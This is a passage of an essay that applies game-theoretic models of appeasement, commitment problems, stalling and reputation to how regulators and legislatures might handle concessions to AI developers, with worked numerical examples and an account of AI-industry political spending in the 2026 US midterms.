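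Waiting is even more attractive if the outsider isn't getting weaker. Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, model a challenger that can make a small attack followed by a larger one. Some challengers will make the small attack whatever punishment is threatened. Of these, the "sincere" ones then stop, while the "hard" ones go on to the larger attack. Punishing the small attack can't deter either kind and wastes effort on the sincere ones. If everyone knows how much punishing would hurt the defender, its best policy is either to ignore the small attack and commit to punishing the large one, or not to punish at all. When it makes that commitment, challengers who respond to threats stay away, so tolerating a small attack need not signal weakness.

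This policy requires a credible commitment, meaning that the defender must lose more by abandoning its threat than it expects to lose by carrying it out. The result changes when challengers don't know how strong the defender is. Levine and Ohanian find that under some conditions a strong defender punishes a small attack to prove its strength, while a weak one lets it pass and then suffers a large attack, which is the usual lesson of Munich.

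Levine and Ohanian class Turkey as a sincere challenger because it invaded Cyprus in 1974 but did not attack the Greek part of the island or Greece in the next 49 years. They class Vladimir Putin as a hard challenger because Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine after taking Crimea. But they assigned these labels after the fact, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The model also assumes that a given punishment will be no more difficult for the defender to impose later than it is now. This is doubtful for a regulator facing a developer whose money and political influence are growing quickly.

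### When an ambitious developer can pass for a modest one

The staged concession works in the examples above because a developer with unlimited aims soon asks for more. A developer that understands the test, though, may keep quiet until it is too strong to resist. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this is a general problem with rising states. Even hostile ones cooperate while they are weak, because stronger states could otherwise punish them or try to stop their rise. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order. American observers could learn little from this, because a China that did want to overturn it would have had good reason to behave the same way.

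In the first example, suppose that 60 of 100 developers have limited aims and 40 have unlimited ones. The outsider tests them by conceding one step. If half of the ambitious developers hide their aims by keeping quiet, 80 developers make no second demand, and 60 of those have limited aims. The outsider's confidence that a quiet developer has limited aims rises from 60% to 75%. If all 40 hide, its confidence stays at 60% and it learns nothing. Hiding also increases the outsider's losses from the test, because it never resists the developers that hide and loses 10 to each of them instead of 7. The share of developers with limited aims needed to justify the test rises from 1/2 to 3/5 if half of the ambitious developers hide, and to 2/3 if they all do.

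The most ambitious developers may not hide their aims. Yoder notes that in models of this kind, the "greediest" states want the prize so badly that they make their demands at once, even if this provokes opposition. A developer that passes the test is therefore unlikely to be one of the most impatient, but it could still be ambitious and patient, which may be more dangerous.

Developers with limited aims can also fail to prove that their aims are limited. Yoder distinguishes signals that *tie hands*, which hurt the sender only if it breaks its word, from signals that *sink costs*, which hurt it either way. An honest party loses nothing by tying its hands, but most of the ways states try to reassure each other also involve sunk costs. A state that cuts its army, for example, is more exposed to third parties even if it never meant to attack anyone. Similarly, a developer that delays a launch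 for outside testing may lose customers to its rivals however good its intentions. If honest developers refuse to send signals that sink costs, dishonest ones can do less and still look like them.

Some uncooperative behavior is also ambiguous. In the late 19th century, Britain couldn't tell whether the protectionist United States opposed an open world economy or was merely happy to let Britain pay for one. A developer that contributes nothing to shared safety research might be indifferent to safety, or it might expect larger companies to do the work. A developer that won't hand over accident records can say it is protecting trade secrets, which matter less to the regulator than safety. Yoder expects parties with incompatible goals to choose such explanations, since they have an incentive to link their bad behavior to issues that others care little about.

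Outsiders can learn how badly a developer wants something more easily than they can learn its aims. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) shows that a demand can be informative even when making it carries no penalty. In February 1991, Iraq offered to leave Kuwait in 21 days. The United States insisted on seven, which Iraq was much less likely to accept because it would have had to abandon equipment. By giving up an easier deal, the United States showed that the shorter deadline mattered to it. Similarly, a developer that rejects a partial exemption it could easily get, and holds out for a full one, shows that the difference matters to it. But the outsider still doesn't know what the developer will ask for once it has the full exemption.

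A rising party can also try to limit its own future choices. Guest (2026) sketches ways for the United States to show other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so they have less reason to attack first. This would shift some of the work of establishing trust from the declining party to the rising one.

### Keeping some restrictions in place

Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, offers a partial solution to the problem of imitation. The declining state hedges through limited containment of the rising state, short of war. This makes the rising state's cooperation more credible, because a dishonest state gains less from pretending. Yoder finds that such cooperation can be informative enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war, even during large shifts in power.

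Suppose an ambitious developer would gain 3 by making its second demand now, or 5 by behaving modestly until nobody can stop it. It will behave modestly. If the outsider keeps restrictions that reduce the gain from waiting to 2, the developer will make its demand now, while the outsider can still resist it. A developer with limited aims makes no second demand in either case.

These restrictions have value for the outsider even before they prevent any harm. If p is 60% and every ambitious developer hides its aims, the outsider loses 4.6 on average by running the test, so it does better to resist at once and lose 4. If the restrictions lead all the ambitious developers to reveal their aims, the average loss from the test falls to 3.4. The outsider could therefore lose anything less than 0.6 by imposing the restrictions and still do better than by resisting at once.

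Hedging is uncomfortable to defend because it means restricting developers that are behaving well. In Yoder's 2013 dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, which contains an earlier version of the argument, the declining state responds to cooperative signals with limited opposition. A legislator who followed this advice might drop a proposed licensing law but keep inspections and accident reporting, even for a developer with a clean record. If the legislator removed every restriction as a reward for good behavior, an ambitious developer would have the strongest reason to earn it.

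Yoder's dissertation also proposes the opposite kind of test, in which the declining state withdraws from one region and sees whether the rising state tries to take it over. He applies this to Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere, which preceded its rapprochement with the United States. A regulator could similarly suspend one rule in an area where mistakes are reversible. Yoder found that leaders in his cases were largely unaware that such policies could inform them, so the cases are at most evidence that the mechanism can work without anyone planning it.

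In Schram and Yoder's model in *Putting Yourself Out There*, a rising state chooses how far to challenge a declining one, which can respond with anything from doing nothing to full-scale war. They find that the option of a limited response, short of full-scale war, prevents war and lets the rising state reveal its preferences by holding back. An outsider who can only approve everything or shut a developer down can't use this mechanism.

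A supporter of Jervis's spiral model would worry that limited containment is itself a mild punishment and may frighten a developer that had no hostile plans. Yoder accepts that hedging leads to some competition between states with compatible goals, but argues that it stops short of war. The two sides disagree about whether restricting a party changes what it wants. Hedging does little harm if it merely annoys a developer with limited aims, but if it persuades the developer's managers that they need to defeat the regulator, it may create the ambitions the regulator was trying to detect.

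### Stalling

A rising party can also gain time by dragging out negotiations. In 1903, Japan and Russia began negotiating over Manchuria, and Russian diplomats blamed their late replies on bureaucracy, illness in the royal family and the Emperor's holidays. Japan put up with this for months. Then it decided that Russia was using the time to build up its forces, and went to war in 1904. In 1915, China stalled over Japan's Twenty-One Demands while secretly seeking foreign support. Japan suspected nothing until Britain and the United States objected, and then had to drop its harshest demands.

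Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, attributes the different outcomes to Japan's beliefs about why the talks were slow. In Dong's model, a negotiator is either rising, which means it will be stronger if talks drag on, or static. Accidents can delay either kind, and a rising one can also stall on purpose. The opponent sees the delay but not its cause, and must choose between waiting and fighting.

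The opponent waits if it thinks the negotiator is unlikely to be rising, so a rising negotiator can stall until it has the upper hand. If the opponent thinks the negotiator is likely enough to be rising, it fights after any delay, even an innocent one. In Dong's graphs, accidents delay talks 45% of the time. With the values used there, and if the rising side's payoff from war would grow from 0.35 to 0.8, Dong's formulas imply that the opponent waits only if it puts the chance of facing a rising negotiator below about 26%. If it could recognize accidental delays, it would tolerate those as long as the chance was below about 44%.

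Repeated delays eventually reveal a staller. Suppose an opponent starts out 10% sure that it is facing a staller, accidents cause delays 45% of the time, and a staller has a 10% chance in each round of completing its rise, which everyone would notice. Each delay without a visible rise then doubles the odds that the other side is stalling, so four in a row raise the opponent's suspicion from 10% to 64%. A staller can therefore gain only limited time unless it completes its rise before the opponent loses patience.

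Dong's model may make delay by an AI developer look safer than it is. In the model, an innocent delay does no harm because a static negotiator doesn't get stronger. But developers of the most capable AI systems usually get stronger while they negotiate, whatever the reason for the delay. California's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material could describe deliberate obstruction or ordinary caution by lawyers. Either way, the company could keep training AI systems while the state waited for the documents. An outsider therefore needs to consider how much a developer gains from each month of delay, and a deadline can be reasonable even if the outsider believes the developer's excuse.

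### Aims that change after the test

The standard models assume that a party's type never changes. In Dong's model, chance decides at the outset whether a negotiator is rising or static, and Levine and Ohanian's challengers also keep the type they start with. Once a test reveals a party's type, the result therefore holds for the rest of the game. The assumption of fixed types is questionable for companies that have rewritten their goals. Yoder (2026) quotes the political scientist James Fearon, who thought that long-term commitments bind states less firmly "because leaders and circumstances change over time".

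Suppose, as in the earlier example of drift, that a developer with limited aims has a 10% chance each year of acquiring unlimited ones. Suppose also that a developer with unlimited aims has a 5% chance each year of moderating them. One outsider runs a good test and becomes 90% confident that the developer's aims are limited. Another runs no test and is 60% confident. Neither learns anything more.

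| Years since the test | Confidence with the test | Confidence without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| 5 | 58% | 45% | 13 |
| 10 | 44% | 39% | 6 |

Both outsiders' confidence moves toward 33%, which depends only on how often aims change and not on what the test found.

This matters most for concessions that are hard to take back. In the first example, conceding outright made sense if p was above 2/3, and an outsider who is 90% confident that the developer's aims are limited easily meets that threshold. But if the outsider can't withdraw the concession for several years, the probability that the aims stay limited for that whole period must be above 2/3. With a 10% chance of change each year, that probability is 73% over two years and just under 66% over three, so the outsider could justify conceding for two years but not for three.

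Hedging can clarify what a developer wants now, but no test can reveal an ambition the developer doesn't have yet. Restrictions that the outsider keeps for other reasons still limit the damage if the developer's aims widen later.

An outsider's choices can also change a developer's aims. In Jervis's spiral, the punished side adopts wider aims. Suppose, in the numerical example, that resisting a developer with limited aims causes a loss of 6 instead of 4, because some such developers become hostile in response. Conceding outright is then better than resisting now when p is above 55%, and the staged test is better than resisting now when p is above 38%. Concessions may also widen a developer's aims, for instance by attracting investors who expect more concessions, and that would raise the thresholds again.

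If a developer's aims can change, an outsider can test it again every year or two, but only while the outsider is still strong enough to act on what it finds. In Powell's model, the declining side gets weaker between tests, so each failed test does it more harm than the last. Once it would lose as much by resisting a second demand as by conceding outright (a loss of 10 in the first example), another test is no better than giving in.

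## Do concessions strengthen the developer for the next round?

A developer that gains strength from one concession can ask for more in the next dispute, and it can't easily make a credible promise not to. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that this commitment problem can lead states to war even when they understand each other's motives perfectly and would both rather not fight. A declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the settlement it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. So even an outsider who knew a developer's aims would have a reason to hesitate before conceding.

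### Why a stronger party cannot promise restraint

Suppose a regulator and a developer divide control over AI rules each year, and full control is worth 1 a year to either. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so full control forever is worth 10. They can also fight to the finish, which reduces each side's payoff by 1 and gives the winner full control forever. The developer would have a 50% chance of winning this year and a 60% chance from next year on.

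If the regulator fights now, it expects 4 (half of 10, less 1). If it waits, a fight next year will be worth only 3 to it, so the developer can demand a share of 0.7 from then on and the regulator will be just willing to accept. Even if the developer concedes everything this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the regulator. The regulator therefore fights, and each side expects 4, although a permanent even split would have given each 5. The developer would promise that split today, but next year it would do better by breaking the promise. The regulator will also fight now if the developer's chance of winning is going to rise to any level above 56.7%.

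The developer does so well in this example because it makes the final offer. If the regulator made the final offer next year, the developer would settle for 0.5, and waiting would be worth as much as 5.5 to the regulator. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a stricter condition: the rising side can't credibly promise enough to prevent a fight if its expected gain from fighting grows in a single period, after discounting, by more than both sides together save by not fighting. In the example, the developer's chance of winning would have to jump from 50% to more than 77%. Powell finds the same condition behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over strategic territory. An outsider therefore has much more room to reach agreement with a developer that gains a little each year than with one that is about to gain a lot at once.

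### When small concessions add up

In that example the developer gets stronger whatever the regulator does. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied what happens when the concessions themselves shift power. He had territory in mind, but he expected the problem to arise elsewhere, such as when parties design an electoral system that will affect their strength in the legislature.

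In his model, the demanding side holds a share x of whatever is in dispute and would win a conflict with probability p(x). In each round it demands a new share, and the other side yields or fights. A conflict costs the other side c, and δ is the discount factor. The demanding side asks for just enough to leave the other side indifferent between fighting and yielding:

(1 − p(old x)) / (1 − δ) − c = (1 − new x) + δ × [(1 − p(new x)) / (1 − δ) − c].

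The left side is what an outsider expects to get from fighting now, before the developer has had time to use its latest gain. The right side is what the outsider expects to get from yielding, which is the share it keeps this round plus the discounted value of its weaker position in the next round.

Take c = 1, δ = 0.9 and a starting share of 0.5. If p(x) = x, the developer's share grows by c(1 − δ)² = 0.01 each round. At the start, the outsider expects 4 from fighting. If it yields, it keeps 0.49 and enters the next round with a position worth 3.9, for a total of 0.49 + 0.9 × 3.9 = 4. So it yields, and the next round works the same way. After 50 rounds it has nothing left. It might give up sooner, because by round 40 it holds only 0.1, and the losses from fighting would cancel out what it could expect to win.

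Strategists call this *salami tactics* because no single slice is worth a fight. The outsider resists harder because shares affect power. If they didn't, the developer would demand 0.6 at once and stop there. Instead, it needs ten rounds to reach 0.6 and then keeps demanding more.

The result changes if each concession shifts power less. Suppose p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x over the middle range, so ten extra points of control add only five points to the developer's chance of winning. The developer's demands then converge on a share of 0.7. At that share the outsider expects 3 from a fight, the same as it gets by keeping 0.3 forever, so it would fight any larger demand. The table also shows a steeper case, in which ten points of control add fifteen points to the chance of winning.

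| Round | Developer's share if 10 points of control add 5 to its chance of winning | If they add 10 | If they add 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Whether concessions keep leading to further concessions therefore depends on how much each one shifts power. With these numbers, the developer stops before reaching full control only if ten more points of control raise its chance of winning by fewer than eight points.

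An outsider can't judge the danger from the size of the early demands. By round 10, the developer has gained the least in the steepest case, even though it will soon take everything there. It asks for less in that case because the outsider has more to fear from each concession and would fight over a larger one.

How fast the outsider loses ground also depends on how much a conflict would hurt it and how patient it is. If it would lose 2 in a conflict instead of 1, the slices in the middle column double and it has nothing left after 25 rounds. If it is very patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, the slices shrink to 0.0001 and the process takes 5,000 rounds. A regulator with a small legal budget and an election coming up is vulnerable because a conflict would hurt it more and it has less time to wait.

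In Fearon's model, the two sides never fight as long as a side's chance of winning, p(x), rises smoothly with its share x of the stakes, and they can divide the stakes as finely as they like. This holds even when one side ends up with nothing.

### When one concession tips the balance

Power may also jump at a threshold, as when an army takes a mountain pass. Suppose a developer has half of the control but would win a fight with a probability of 65%. It expects 5.5 from fighting and 5 from leaving things as they are, so it demands more. If any further concession would raise its chance of winning to 85%, the outsider expects 2.5 from fighting now and less than 1 from yielding, so it fights. Both would do better with a permanent split of 0.6 to 0.4, worth 6 to the developer and 4 to the outsider, but the developer can't commit to stopping at 0.6.

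Fearon's 1995 article gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use the islands to press them for more. The Soviet Union invaded, although Fearon thinks both sides clearly wanted to avoid a war.

In Fearon's model, even a very small jump in power can start a conflict if both sides are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the damage from fighting as a one-time loss, which is trivial compared with an endless stream of future benefits. If fighting instead destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to start a conflict. The minimum is 11 percentage points if fighting destroys a tenth of the value, and 25 points if it destroys a fifth. By this reasoning, an outsider needn't refuse a concession just because it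 shifts power abruptly.

### Paying a developer not to build up power

Outsiders may be able to stop the shift in power by offering more. In a *grand bargain*, the declining side makes a generous standing offer and withdraws it if the other side builds up its power. Britain made piecemeal concessions to Russia in Central Asia in 1873, 1885 and 1895. It then tried a grand bargain in 1907, when new Russian railways threatened to speed up the shift, and settled the two countries' disputes over Afghanistan, Tibet and Iran together.

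Such an offer can benefit both sides because building up power is expensive. When p(x) = x, the developer's growing share is worth 6 to it in total, and the outsider is left with 4. Suppose the developer must also spend 0.05 a round on lawyers, lobbyists and computing capacity to turn its gains into strength, which reduces its net gain to about 5.5. If the outsider offers a permanent share of 0.57 on condition that the developer stops building up power, the developer gets 5.7 and the outsider 4.3, so both do better than with piecemeal concessions.

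The developer could still accept the generous share and keep building. The bargain holds only if the developer expects the outsider to notice and fight. That threat is believable while fighting could still prevent many further losses, but not after most of the power has shifted. An outsider who wants a grand bargain should therefore seek it early and base it on a form of power it can observe, such as the size of training runs.

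Chadefaux (2011) argues in *Bargaining over power* that rivals can negotiate over the sources of their strength as well as over what they are competing for. In his basic model, rivals who can do this never fight, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. One of his examples is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. Another is France's order on 30 July 1914 to pull its troops back ten kilometers from the German border, though France was at war with Germany within days.

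Chadefaux argues that third parties and domestic politics can make such deals too difficult. For an AI developer, the obvious third parties are its rivals, since it may refuse to limit its training runs unless they do too. Chadefaux also finds that the peaceful result in Fearon's 1996 model depends on both sides valuing the future equally, which is doubtful when one of them faces an election.

An outsider can also accept the developer's growth and ask for something that strengthens the outsider's own position. European powers once expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too, a practice called *compensation*. Likewise, a legislature that lets a developer expand could require it to fund a larger inspectorate, which would do more to preserve the balance between them than requiring it to publish another report.

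### Which concessions transfer the most power

Nobody has measured p(x) for an AI developer, so any ranking of real concessions is a judgment. The list below starts with the concessions that probably transfer the most power.

| Concession | What the developer gains for the next dispute | How easily the outsider can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Federal pre-emption of state law | Fewer opponents with legal power over it | Only through a new act of Congress |
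| Permission to raise capital | Money for chips, staff, lawyers and politics | Hardly at all once the developer has spent it |
| Government contracts | A customer that finds it hard to do without the developer | Easily at first, less so as dependence grows |
| A delayed deadline | Time to grow before a rule applies | The rule takes effect unless the outsider delays it again |

Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, comes closest to Fearon's mountain pass. Each state that can pass and enforce its own AI laws is a separate opponent for a developer, and Congress could take that power from all of them in one vote. How much power the developer gains depends on what replaces the state laws. Much of the states' power passes to a federal regulator if Congress sets strict national rules and pays for their enforcement, but most of it passes to the developers if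 Congress sets no rules. Congress could also make a smaller concession, for example by overriding state rules on model testing but leaving those on fraud and child safety alone.

Capital is the most flexible source of power. In any later dispute, OpenAI can use the $6.6 billion that its restructuring protected, including against the attorneys general who let the restructuring go ahead. But permission to raise capital gives a developer less power than it appears to if investors would have found another way to put their money into AI.

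Government contracts can strengthen either side. At first, an agency has some power over the developer because it can cancel. Once the agency has built its daily work around the developer's models, cancelling would disrupt the agency too, and officials elsewhere in the government may hesitate to sue or fine the developer. An agency can slow this shift by keeping a second supplier.

A single delay is usually the mildest of the four concessions, because the outsider keeps the rule and gives up only time. If the developer's chance of winning a dispute rises by six percentage points a year, a six-month delay raises it by three. An outsider who grants one delay after another is making a larger concession in small steps.

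### What political money bought in 2026

Developers' political spending gives some idea of how well they can turn money into power. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light federal regulation, began work in August 2025. Its main committees are super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) recounts that the network followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a large fund to support friendly candidates and punish hostile ones in both parties. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its biggest named donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife.

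The network spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter regulation and has backing from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. So people connected with one developer were paying to offset the influence of people connected with another. The two sides disagree most about pre-emption, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. This suggests that both expect pre-emption to shift a lot of power.

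Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. These figures are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. The group's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. But money alone is unlikely to explain that result, because Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores while Public First spent $15 million for him.

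The industry's committees then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that they changed tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). One of those was the Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina, where two industry-backed committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican who lost.

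Individual donors gave larger sums. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) put the Brockmans' contributions at $50 million and those of the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz at $116 million, most of it for Republicans. Democrats won decisively, and some called the result a mandate to act against the technology companies. In an exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

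Judging by these results, developers and their investors have not found it easy to buy political power, which makes the snowballing cases in Fearon's model less likely. But some of their influence would not show in election results. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries partly to shape candidates' views on AI, and any effect on those views will appear in later votes in Congress. Some legislators may also have dropped AI bills to avoid becoming the next target. The network intends to spend again in 2028.

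More capital might not buy a developer much more political influence. In early 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion, not counting the new money they put in. Leading the Future's $54 million is less than 0.01% of that, and much of it came from individuals rather than the company. Lack of money clearly did not limit the industry's spending. If a concession on capital strengthens a developer in later disputes, it probably does so by paying for better models and wider use, which make the developer harder to do without.

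### Would developers grow stronger anyway?

Critics of resistance can object that concessions explain little of the growth in developers' power, because investors supply the capital and competition forces each developer to expand. If a state had blocked OpenAI's restructuring, some of the money might have gone to Anthropic or Google, and outsiders would have faced an equally strong industry.

If this is right, refusing concessions achieves less than Fearon's 1996 model implies. Grand bargains would also be harder to maintain, because a developer can't promise to stop a shift in power it doesn't control. Outsiders would have a reason to trade early, since a permission the developer needs today may be worth nothing to it once it can do what it wants without one.

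Even a small contribution from a concession can matter. Suppose that investment alone would raise the developer's chance of winning from 50% to 56% by next year, and that a concession would add one more point. The concession would account for only a seventh of the growth. In the first example, however, the regulator does better to fight if the chance will rise above 56.7%, so the extra point rules out a peaceful settlement.

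The effects of capital and concessions are also hard to separate, because investors care about the rules. OpenAI's investors tied their terms to a restructuring that two attorneys general could have contested. Some of the growth that critics attribute to capital may therefore have depended on earlier concessions, or on investors expecting later ones.

The objection is much weaker for pre-emption. A developer can raise money from many investors, and if it can't, its rivals may. But however much they raise, only Congress or the courts can take away a state's power to pass and enforce its own AI laws.

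## Does one concession invite demands from others?

When an outsider gives way to one developer, others who see it may conclude that the outsider will give way to them too, even if the concession gives them no new power. Opponents of appeasement rely heavily on this argument because it gives outsiders a reason to resist demands that would not be worth a fight on their own.

### The chain-store paradox

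In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), the economist Reinhard Selten tested this reasoning on a simple game and found that it seemed to fail. A chain store faces one potential competitor after another, each in a different town, and the usual version has 20 towns. The store earns 5 in a town where it has no competitor, 2 where it shares the market and 0 where it starts a price war. A competitor earns 1 by staying out, 2 by sharing the market and 0 in a price war.

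According to game theory, the store should share every market. In the last town there are no later competitors to deter, so the store will share the market, and the last competitor will enter. A price war in the 19th town therefore can't deter anyone, so the store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Yet fighting the first few competitors looks obviously better. If the store fought three and scared off the other 17, it would earn 85, compared with 40 from sharing every market. Selten found this clash between game theory and plausible behavior disturbing, and thought that explaining what people really do would require a theory of limited rationality.

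Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, offered another solution, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a similar one the same year. In Selten's game, competitors know exactly what the store gains or loses from a price war. In Kreps and Wilson's version, competitors think there is a small chance that the store is a "tough" type that likes fighting. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early, because sharing a market even once would prove that it isn't tough, and every later competitor would enter. With the payoffs above, a 1% chance that the store is tough is enough to keep the first 14 competitors out. Competitors start to enter only in the last six towns, where the store has little left to protect.

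### A regulator facing two developers

Treisman reduces the game to two challengers. Suppose a regulator asks two developers, one after the other, to comply with a safety rule. If a developer complies, the regulator gains 2 and the developer loses 2. If it refuses, the regulator can accept the refusal or take it to court, and each side loses 1 by going to court. A strong regulator wins in court and gets compliance, while a weak one gets nothing. The developers think there is a 50% chance that the regulator is strong.

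Suppose the first developer refuses. A strong regulator fights, because it gains 2 and spends 1. A weak regulator would lose 1, so it would fight only to scare the second developer.

If weak regulators never fought, a fight would prove that the regulator was strong, and the second developer would always comply. A weak regulator could then gain 2 by giving up 1, so it would want to fight. If weak regulators always fought, a fight would not show whether the regulator was strong. The second developer would still see a 50% chance of losing 3 (2 for compliance and 1 for the fight), an average loss of 1.5. It would lose 2 by complying, so it would refuse, and the weak regulator would gain nothing from having fought.

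In equilibrium, a weak regulator fights the first developer half the time. Of 100 regulators, all 50 strong ones and 25 of the 50 weak ones fight, so a fight raises the second developer's belief that the regulator is strong from 50% to 67%. The second developer then expects to lose 2 whether it complies or refuses, and it complies half the time. This gives a weak regulator an average gain of 1 from the second developer, which exactly offsets its loss from fighting the first. If the regulator does not fight the first developer, the second knows that the regulator is weak and refuses.

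Bluffing therefore gains a weak regulator nothing on average in this example, and it doesn't stop the first developer from refusing. It works better for a regulator that already has a reputation for strength. If developers start out 70% sure that the regulator is strong, a weak one would always fight a refusal, and the first developer complies because it would expect to lose 2.4 by refusing.

### When the first fight uses up the staff

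Treisman's main change is to drop the assumption, made so far, that the regulator can fight the second developer as well as it fought the first. After one fight, a strong regulator wins only t/α from the next, where t is the value of compliance and α is greater than 1. If α is 3, perhaps because the first case has tied up most of the agency's lawyers and engineers, the regulator gives up 1 to fight again and gains only 0.67. The second developer knows that even a strong regulator would then let it off.

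The table shows what happens after the first developer refuses, if developers start out 70% sure that the regulator is strong.

| Regulator's resources | Response to the first refusal | Second developer | Strong regulator's total | Weak regulator's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Fights | Complies | 3 | 1 |
| Unlimited | Lets it off | Refuses | 1 | 0 |
| Limited | Fights | Refuses | 1 | −1 |
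| Limited | Lets it off | Complies | 2 | 2 |

When resources are limited, strong and weak regulators both do better by conceding to the first developer. Because both types concede, the second developer learns nothing from the concession and remains 70% sure that the regulator is strong. It would expect to lose 2.1 by refusing, so it complies. Conceding preserves the regulator's existing reputation here but can't create one, so a second developer that started out less than 67% sure would refuse anyway.

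Treisman compares *deterrence equilibria*, in which even a weak regulator would fight the first refusal, with *appeasement equilibria*, in which both types let the first developer off and the second complies. If k is the cost of a fight and p the initial belief that the regulator is strong, the conditions are:

- deterrence: αk ≤ t ≤ αkp / (α − p)
- appeasement: k ≤ t ≤ the smaller of 2αk and kp / (1 − p).

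When k = 1, p = 0.9 and α = 1.5, deterrence equilibria exist if compliance is worth between 1.5 and 2.25, and appeasement equilibria exist if it is worth between 1 and 3. Below 1.5, even a strong regulator would not find a second fight worthwhile. Above 2.25, the second developer would save so much by refusing that it would rather risk a fight with a weakened regulator than comply, although a weak regulator might still bluff some of the time. Between 1.5 and 2.25, both kinds of equilibrium are possible, and the result depends on what each side expects. If the first fight at least halves what the regulator could win from the second, there are no deterrence equilibria.

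The result for high stakes is less convincing than the one for low stakes. In the example, it holds only if the second developer would take a fight as a sign of weakness, which Treisman admits might seem unreasonable. If the developer took a fight as a sign of strength instead, appeasement equilibria would disappear for values between 1.5 and 3. They would survive below 1.5, and at higher stakes if the first fight is exhausting enough.

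A regulator can also appease in advance by demanding less from developers that have less to lose in court. If a developer is 70% sure that the regulator is strong and would lose 1 in court, it will accept a loss of up to 2.33 from a rule. If it would lose only 0.5 in court, it will accept a loss of no more than 1.17. This makes sense for the regulator but is a poor way to reduce risk from AI. The developers that have the least to lose in court are probably also the ones building the most capable models, and they would get the weakest rules.

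### Imperial Britain and Habsburg Spain

Between 1895 and 1902, Britain gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border, the right to build a canal in Central America and Alaska's border. One British newspaper warned that surrender would only bring more demands. But Britain was worried about France and Russia, and at its height the Boer War kept 300,000 British troops in South Africa. When French and British forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy prepared for war and the French backed down. The usual chain-store reasoning, in which giving way to one challenger encourages others, would have predicted that France would treat the earlier retreat over Venezuela as an invitation.

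Spain did the opposite. Under the Duke of Lerma, it had made peace with England in 1604 and signed a truce with the Dutch in 1609, but the ministers who took over in 1618 thought that any defeat would bring down the rest of the empire, so they fought to protect Spain's reputation. By that logic, Spain's war in Italy over the succession in Mantua should have impressed the Dutch, but it also drew money away from the Spanish army in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630. By 1640 Spain couldn't prevent revolts in Catalonia and Portugal.

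Treisman says these cases illustrate his theory but don't test it. Plague, drought and economic depression also contributed to Spain's decline. Still, the British case counts against the claim that every public concession leads to a challenge from someone else.

An agency with few staff is in a position like Britain's. If it has 12 enforcement lawyers and a case against a large developer takes eight of them for two years, every other developer knows that the agency can't start another case of that size during that time. Settling a minor dispute leaves its lawyers free, which keeps its threat against the others credible. But this works only if developers already believe that the agency would use its lawyers. A new agency that has never brought a case has no such reputation, so it may have to fight early, even over something minor.

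Court cases can also make an agency stronger. A victory may set a precedent or uncover evidence that makes the next case easier, and the staff learn from it. Treisman notes that appeasement is never an equilibrium if fighting strengthens the fighter. An agency should therefore be more willing to fight over a legal question that applies to every developer than over the unusual facts of one developer's case.

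### When waiting looks strong and when it looks weak

The defender in Levine and Ohanian's model also benefits from ignoring a small first attack, but for a different reason. It faces a single challenger and, by waiting, learns whether a larger attack will follow.

Suppose a regulator threatens to punish serious safety breaches. Of 100 developers, 20 would commit a minor breach whatever the regulator threatened, and ten of those would go on to commit a serious one. If the other 80 believe the threat, they commit neither, because a minor breach is worth little to them without the serious one. The regulator then has to punish only ten developers. Even a weak regulator, which finds punishment difficult, may prefer that to the embarrassment of abandoning its threat. Weak and strong regulators then behave alike, both ignoring minor breaches, which makes this a *pooling equilibrium*.

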